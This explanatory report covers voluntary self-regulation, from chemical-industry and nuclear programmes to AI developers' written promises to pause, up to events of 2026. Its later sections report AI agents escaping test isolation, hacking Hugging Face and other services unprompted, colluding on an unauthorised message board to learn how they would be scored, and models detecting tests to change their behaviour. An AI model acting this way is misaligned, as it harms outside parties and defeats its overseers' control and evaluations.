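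The call not to build mirror-image bacteria has no planned end. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune defences and natural predators, which recognise their targets partly by shape. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create the bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror-image cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that research.

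Nobody was known to have built a mirror-image bacterium by the end of 2025, but this is weak evidence that the halt is working, because nobody had been close to doing so. The halt was still voluntary, with no binding international rule. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed how far short of a living cell researchers should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make them much easier to produce. Building that ribosome would also be one of the hardest steps towards a complete bacterium, so some scientists want research to stop before then. Others think that would sacrifice valuable medicines to prevent a distant danger.

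## How voluntary programmes perform when they are measured

Most of the companies in sections 2 to 7 are well known because something went badly wrong. A company that quietly withdrew a dangerous product in time would have left no lawsuit or leaked memos, so famous cases could make firms look less responsible than they usually are. Several research groups have reduced this problem by following large numbers of firms, whether or not they caused a scandal.

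The programmes in these studies asked firms to reduce a harm while staying in business, which is easier than halting, so good results would be weak evidence that firms will stop. Poor results would be a bad sign, because a firm that will not pay for a modest improvement is unlikely to give up its main product.

### Why members are hard to compare with non-members

Firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members may already differ from other firms when they join. This is called selection bias. A programme that has no effect will appear to work if it attracts firms that were already planning to install cleaner equipment, because its members will improve faster than other firms. It will appear to do harm if it attracts firms that are finding it hard to cut pollution and want some protection from critics.

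Researchers therefore compare members with non-members that are in the same line of business and have a similar size and record. They also have to account for whatever made the members join, which is much harder because they usually cannot observe it.

### Responsible Care

American chemical manufacturers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to take part.

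The programme's codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a firm could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

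King and Lenox used the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the EPA between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical based on the size of spill that requires an emergency response, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount.

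Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record. But few firms joined or left during the period, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half in these years, but the improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members.

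Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection bias more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods relied on companies joining as a whole. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the company, but that pressure does not directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner after the company joins, the programme is a plausible cause.

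They found that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The method would fail if Dow's plants affected one another. Responsible Care would look better than it was if engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, and worse than it was if Dow moved its dirtiest work to Louisiana.

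The exact figure is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no change on average and an increase of 7 to 9% only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later version found that the programme reduced pollution overall. In the draft, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among participants and only 2.6% among other firms, but such a simple comparison can be misleading. The difference may partly reflect the fact that members tended to be larger and to start out dirtier, since King and Lenox found that larger firms and dirtier firms improved faster whether or not they joined.

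Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. The two-firm example in section 1 suggests a reason for the difference. A firm bears a large share of the harm from an explosion, which destroys its plant and injures its staff, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

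In 2002 the industry responded to King and Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. In 2005 it began requiring all participants to get independent certification (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*), too late for any of these studies to test the effect.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It later announced that the companies had reached the second goal a year early. But the EPA measured both cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began. If releases had fallen by 10% a year from 1988 without any programme, they would have been 34% lower by 1992 and 52% lower by 1995. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and governments were already phasing them out under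 the Montreal Protocol (section 7).

Researchers disagree about whether the programme added anything to this decline. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that it led to significant reductions. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time that affected all firms (recounted in Innes and Sam, *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, 2008). Some participants may also have cut their reported releases by recycling more waste rather than producing less of it. But there is evidence that participants took more steps than other firms to prevent pollution at its source, although this difference faded after the programme ended.

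A literature review by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) lists two studies that found voluntary programmes of this kind effective, three that found them ineffective and two, both on Responsible Care, that found them counterproductive. The 33/50 programme may well have helped a little, but its effect was much smaller than the fall in releases that the EPA reported.

### Climate targets that expired in 2020

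Many firms make their own promises without joining a programme. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. Most of these targets are not yet due, but *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 firms whose targets expired in 2020. Those targets covered at least 80% of the emissions from a firm's own operations or from the energy it bought, and the average promised cut was 24%.

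| Outcome | Firms | Announced the outcome in a press release | Outcome covered by the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Dropped from view | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

A target disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it without saying whether it had met it. The Finnish airline Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements but had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Only two energy companies admitted missing a target, but 39% of energy companies let theirs disappear, the highest share of any industry.

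Some of the firms that went silent had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. Jiang and colleagues used emissions data to check the outcomes of some silent firms and found that 63% of those had missed their targets. If that share applied to all 320 silent firms, about 28% of the 1,041 firms missed their targets.

That is a much better record than those of BP and the banks (section 3), and evidence that firms often do what they say. But these firms were larger and had better environmental records than others that reported to the same database, and they mostly judged their own success. The study also did not test whether they would have cut their emissions as much without a target. A 24% cut over several years may be little more than a firm would achieve by replacing old equipment and buying electricity from a cleaner grid.

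Jiang and colleagues found almost no penalties for firms that missed their targets. These firms saw no significant fall in their share price, the tone of their press coverage or their environmental ratings, and shareholders did not put forward more environmental proposals. Announcing a target had improved both press coverage and ratings. A firm could therefore gain most of the benefit to its reputation before doing anything to meet its target, a weakness in reputational incentives anticipated in section 1.

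The three firms whose failures reached the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz did 4 to 6% worse than expected over roughly two weeks around the articles, though two cases cannot show that the articles were the cause. All three firms had admitted the failure in their own reports, so the few penalties fell on firms that had been honest. Two thirds of the reports by firms that missed a target did not admit it.

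### The nuclear operators' institute

The most favourable evidence for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them have belonged to it since. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits INPO with transforming safety in the industry. In October 2026 Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, recommended nuclear self-regulation as a blueprint for AI companies.

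INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes its plant inspections. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, including staff from rival companies, visits each plant to watch operators handle simulated emergencies and to examine maintenance, training and management. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety) and reports the rating privately to the plant owner's chief executive.

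Chief executives must also attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, who ran a company with both nuclear and coal-fired plants, told the publication that he always knew what was happening at his nuclear station but was less sure about two of his coal units.

INPO shares its reports with the industry's mutual insurer. It can also suspend an operator that refuses to fix serious problems, which would make insurance harder to get. As of 2007, it had never needed to. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the reasons INPO works, along with numerical grades and pressure from the rest of the industry.

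The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stands behind INPO and can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. However, the NRC was not always a strict regulator. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the government watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

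Nuclear plants became much more reliable after INPO's founding. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have generated at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

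These are INPO's own figures. Its peer inspections plausibly contributed to the improvement, but nobody can say how much, because all the operators joined at once and there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also introduced many new rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns because a reactor earns money only when it is running.

INPO also failed to prevent one of the industry's most serious lapses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. The NRC had missed the corrosion too. INPO blamed the plant's poor safety culture and had every other American plant review its own.

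Nuclear operators had unusually good reasons to police each other. Another meltdown anywhere could have led the public to demand the closure of every plant, so each operator stood to lose from the others' mistakes. Most were also regional monopolies in INPO's early years, so they could spend more on safety without losing customers to operators that spent less. In the terms of section 1, *s* was high and replacement was low. Even so, INPO's task was to make reactors safer to run, and the NRC still decided whether they should run at all.

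### Self-regulation to forestall law

Firms also regulate themselves to keep governments from regulating them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, gives this as one reason for Responsible Care. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explain the logic in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). People who want a stricter law must pay to organise a campaign, and firms can discourage them by cutting pollution just enough that the campaign is no longer worth the trouble.

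Suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 units, each worth 1 to the public, and a campaign to pass it would cost 4. If firms do nothing, the public gains 6 by campaigning. If firms voluntarily cut 6 units, the law would add only 4, the same as the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. The public gains 6 either way, but the firms have avoided 4 units of cuts. If a campaign would cost 9, firms need to cut only 1 unit, and if it would cost more than 10, they don't need to cut anything.

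In this model, how much firms do voluntarily depends on how easily the public could force them to do more. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups.

The result that the public does not lose depends on people being able to see what firms have done. If people cannot tell a real cut from a promise, firms can forestall a law with the promise alone. The climate targets that vanished in 2020 suggest that firms can often do this. Firms may also do less once the threat of a law has passed, unless they have already paid for cleaner equipment.

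### What separates better schemes from worse

The broadest comparison of voluntary schemes is *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity. It scored 161 schemes from around the world on up to three measures: how ambitious their targets were, whether participants met them and how many firms took part. Of these schemes, 82% did poorly on at least one measure. One poor score is enough to make a scheme ineffective. For example, ambitious targets achieve little if hardly any firms join, even if every participant meets them.

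The RSPB campaigns for environmental laws, so it had an interest in this result. It could score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three measures because it lacked enough information on the rest, and it could rarely tell whether a scheme had caused the changes that followed it.

An outside threat is the best-supported feature that might make a scheme work. In the RSPB's sample, 34% of the schemes that governments had combined with other policies or backed with a credible threat of regulation had no poor score on any measure assessed, compared with 8% of the others. The gap may partly reflect where governments choose to intervene, and the other group includes schemes for which the RSPB had no information about threats. But the theory of Maxwell and his colleagues predicts the same pattern, and INPO also fits it.

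Rewards may work as well as threats. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) mention a Mexican programme that lets firms delay inspections and possible fines if they are certified as clean.

The case for independent checking is reasonable but less well tested. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the Tuck School of Business's account of Andrew King's research, says that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. INPO has inspectors, and Responsible Care had none when it performed badly. But Responsible Care also lacked penalties, so its failure does not show which absence mattered more. Section 9 considers who checks the promises of AI developers.

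Evidence on publicity is mixed. In the study of climate targets, firms whose emissions got more press coverage were more likely to meet their targets. But where environmental reporting was compulsory, 57% of firms met their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, mainly because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more scrutiny may drop a target rather than be seen to miss it, or that firms elsewhere may exaggerate their success. A disclosure rule would need to cover abandoned targets as well as current ones.

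Voluntary programmes also seem to work better when the body that sets the standards does not lobby for the industry. INPO does not promote nuclear power, but in offshore drilling the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, concluded that this had made the institute's standards less reliable. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

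From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies operated in both, so their values can hardly explain the difference. European governments required each operator to show that it had a complete system for managing safety, a rule that the Petroleum Institute had resisted in the United States for years. The comparison is better evidence for strict regulation than for separating standards from lobbying, since the regions differed in both.

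Even well-designed voluntary schemes may be unsuitable for some dangers. Morgenstern and Pizer's *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* concludes from seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory rules. The RSPB advises against relying on voluntary schemes where nearly every firm must comply, or where the risks are serious and irreversible or poorly understood. This advice is a judgement about what is at stake if a scheme fails, and the RSPB's scores do not directly test it.

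## AI developers' written promises to stop

Leading AI developers began signing voluntary safety commitments in 2023, and within a year many had promised in writing to stop if their models became too dangerous. These promises are more detailed than DuPont's 1975 promise (section 7), which never defined "reputable evidence". They have also changed much more often. By July 2026 Anthropic was on the ninth version of its policy and had dropped its promise to stop even if its rivals carried on.

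### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. None of the commitments was a promise to stop, none carried penalties, and the government set up no system to monitor them.

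Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and gave each company a 1 or 0 for each indicator. They used only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

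OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score was 53%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, none scored more than two thirds, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is too high to match the individual scores.) The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is misleading because companies whose models produced neither could get full marks.

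A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. Some of the points were generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's business practices better (the selection bias described in section 8).

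### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, went further. Each agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to publish, by the next summit in Paris in February 2025, a plan for staying below it. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. This was a conditional promise, as defined in section 1.

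The Seoul promise made no exception for what rivals might do, but each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for choosing weak ones. Most large developers did publish documents, and Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new or updated ones from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the time of the Paris summit.

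### How a safety policy works

Most of these documents, called frontier safety policies, turn the promise into a rule with four parts: a danger threshold, a test, a required safeguard and a consequence. For biological weapons, a model might reach the threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make one. The developer tests for this by giving the model relevant tasks and asking experts to try to get dangerous help from it. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must have safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that prevents theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the release or stops training.

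Testing is the hardest part to get right. A model that fails a dangerous task might succeed with better instructions or tools, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single test as a lower bound on what the model can do. The company makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so a model might pass because it recognised the test.

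Developers also need to test early, because a model that crosses a threshold during training is already worth stealing. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety margin in the scale of training. A year later the company admitted it could not predict a model's abilities precisely enough to be confident of any such margin, and dropped the figure.

### Three policies compared

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind expanded its framework in September 2025 to cover models that manipulate people or resist human control.

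| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | A model that could automate AI research, but only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals have strong safeguards | A "High" capability delays release until safeguards are ready; a "Critical" one also stops development | A model nears a critical capability and the available safeguards are not enough; a halt is then one option |
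| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Internal safety councils |
| Can a rival's conduct loosen the rule? | Yes | Yes, on four conditions | Yes, if other developers do not adopt similar measures |
| Who may change the text | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the internal safety group | The company |

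The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. The trust and the board must both approve a decision to go ahead if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

No outsider can order a halt under any of these policies. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. If a model could automate AI research, and the published version of its risk assessment leaves out important information, Anthropic must also let independent experts examine that assessment and publish their criticisms. OpenAI promises only that it "may" seek outside opinions. The nuclear operators' institute in section 8, by contrast, sent its own inspectors and could suspend a member.

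Because each company can change the text of its own promise, the promise lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. Wildeford recalls that in 2018, after employee protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and that it withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition. Rost considers voluntary commitments the most weakly designed of six arrangements for governing AI, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

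### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

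Anthropic retained its promise to stop in the next three versions of its policy but loosened some of the rules around it. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months, after completing one round three days late. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a written argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. A footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

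Anthropic relaxed its next security standard just before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it dropped the requirement to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it announced that it was applying the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that insiders added little to the danger, because criminals were more likely to get around a model's filters than to steal its weights. That may well be right.

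Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026, when it divided its policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever others do and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the problem of replacement from section 1. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

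Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if AI training normally becomes 9 times more effective in a year, it would have to become 81 times more effective. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition does not hold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

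If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

The first promise allows Anthropic to stop alone when no rival is close enough to replace it. The second suits the assurance game in section 1, where a firm stops if it is sure that its rival will. Neither applies in a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Uncertainty also makes a halt less likely, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, who may keep their progress secret.

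Anthropic can still choose to pause in other situations, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. If it goes ahead in a close race, it must publish why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and partly justifies its decision by citing rivals, it must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic can meet both requirements without stopping.

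In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. thezvi asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. The criticism is largely fair. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause for cases where rivals are close behind, which is when such a promise matters most. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, unless Anthropic decides that a risk is tolerable whenever its rivals impose it too.

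In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly and before it faced a choice over any actual model. The 2024 footnote had also made the old promise less firm than it looked. Outsiders can plan better around a limited promise a company means to keep than around a broad one it will abandon under pressure. But they cannot be sure the new promise will last longer than the old one.

In June 2026 Anthropic called on developers to establish a collective way to slow down or pause if AI systems begin improving themselves faster than society can manage, and warned again that stopping alone could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). As of October, it planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That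 plan is part of a safety roadmap whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did, and to help that project instead. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI also promised not to develop a model further if its risk remained critical after safeguards.

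In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

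Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The conditions limit how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but they still allow a large reduction. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and a rival released a dangerous model with a score of 40, OpenAI could drop from 90 to 41 but no lower. The third condition also becomes easier to meet as more rivals release dangerous models, because each additional model adds less to the total risk.

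It would be hard to tell whether OpenAI had lowered its requirements. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the standard for a "High" model is very vague. For instance, safeguards against misuse must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

The "Critical" threshold first mattered on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules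 after the Hugging Face breach*). New monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing costs.

A company may have good reasons to revise a rule when it first has to apply it, because by then it knows much more about the danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them, which would be stricter than testing a finished model. But a company that rewrites its rules as it reaches the threshold can also make them easier to meet. Section 10 describes how OpenAI and others paused.

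### A proposal for pausing together

The exceptions for rivals all reflect the fear of stopping alone. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), published before any of the three companies had adopted such an exception, proposed a way to reduce that fear. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, and would notify the other developers, who would stop similar work too. They would then investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume once the models met a safety threshold.

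Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The other developers, with financial penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
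| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor offered the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept, and that governments should eventually make pausing compulsory. In a survey of 51 experts that they cited, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett did not say how dangerous a capability would have to be, and companies might well disagree about that. They also warned that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and a lagging one might do so to catch up.

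Antitrust law was the most serious practical obstacle. The European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. A joint promise to stop developing a product could fall under either law, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers could reduce this risk by making separate promises without discussing them, much as the banks in section 3 set their own targets, or by learning of a failed test only through an auditor. They also noted that other industries had received exemptions for matters of public importance. The same legal problem returned in 2026, when AI companies discussed slowing down together (section 10).

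### What the law now requires

Some of these promises now have legal backing. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Wildeford adds that common safety practices can influence negligence cases, because courts often judge a company's care by what similar companies do. A developer that abandons a widespread practice might therefore face greater liability after an accident.

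The European Union comes closest to imposing a legal duty to stop. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories agree to continue developing or supplying a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The companies write the criteria for acceptable risk, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

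California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for these companies. The act sets no danger threshold of its own and does not require anyone to stop.

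Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write to comply with AI laws. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for California and the European Union in May 2026. It said that its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In the legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and makes no exception for what rivals do. The document omits the Preparedness Framework's rule that a "Critical" capability stops development.

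A company can also change the framework that California enforces. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need the state's permission. If Anthropic had included its 2023 promise to pause in a framework under this law, it could still have withdrawn the promise in 2026.

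## The calls for a slowdown and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their AI training in the second half of 2026. No law or court required them to, and neither could count on the other to do the same. In the same months, their chief executives and more than a thousand AI company employees called for the industry to slow down, while developers kept releasing stronger models.

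### The Hugging Face break-in and the petition

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. It had reduced the agents' safeguards to see the full extent of those abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, compromised part of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, moved to shut it down and disclosed it the next day.

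METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the break-in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), it found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

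OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own security tests and found three in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems because of a mistake in setting up the test environment. Two companies that the models had reached did not notice until Anthropic told them.

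Later in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, a smaller request than an immediate halt. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

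Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's language. The headline may be too pessimistic about the companies' position. The petition expressed only a preference for stopping together over continuing together, which firms have in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game described in section 1. It did not show whether a company would keep to a joint slowdown once its rivals had slowed.

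### OpenAI's pause in July and August

In late July OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The two-week pause covered its "latest models intended for deployment", according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments, have testers attack them and expand its monitoring. It gave this account on 18 August, after the pause had ended.

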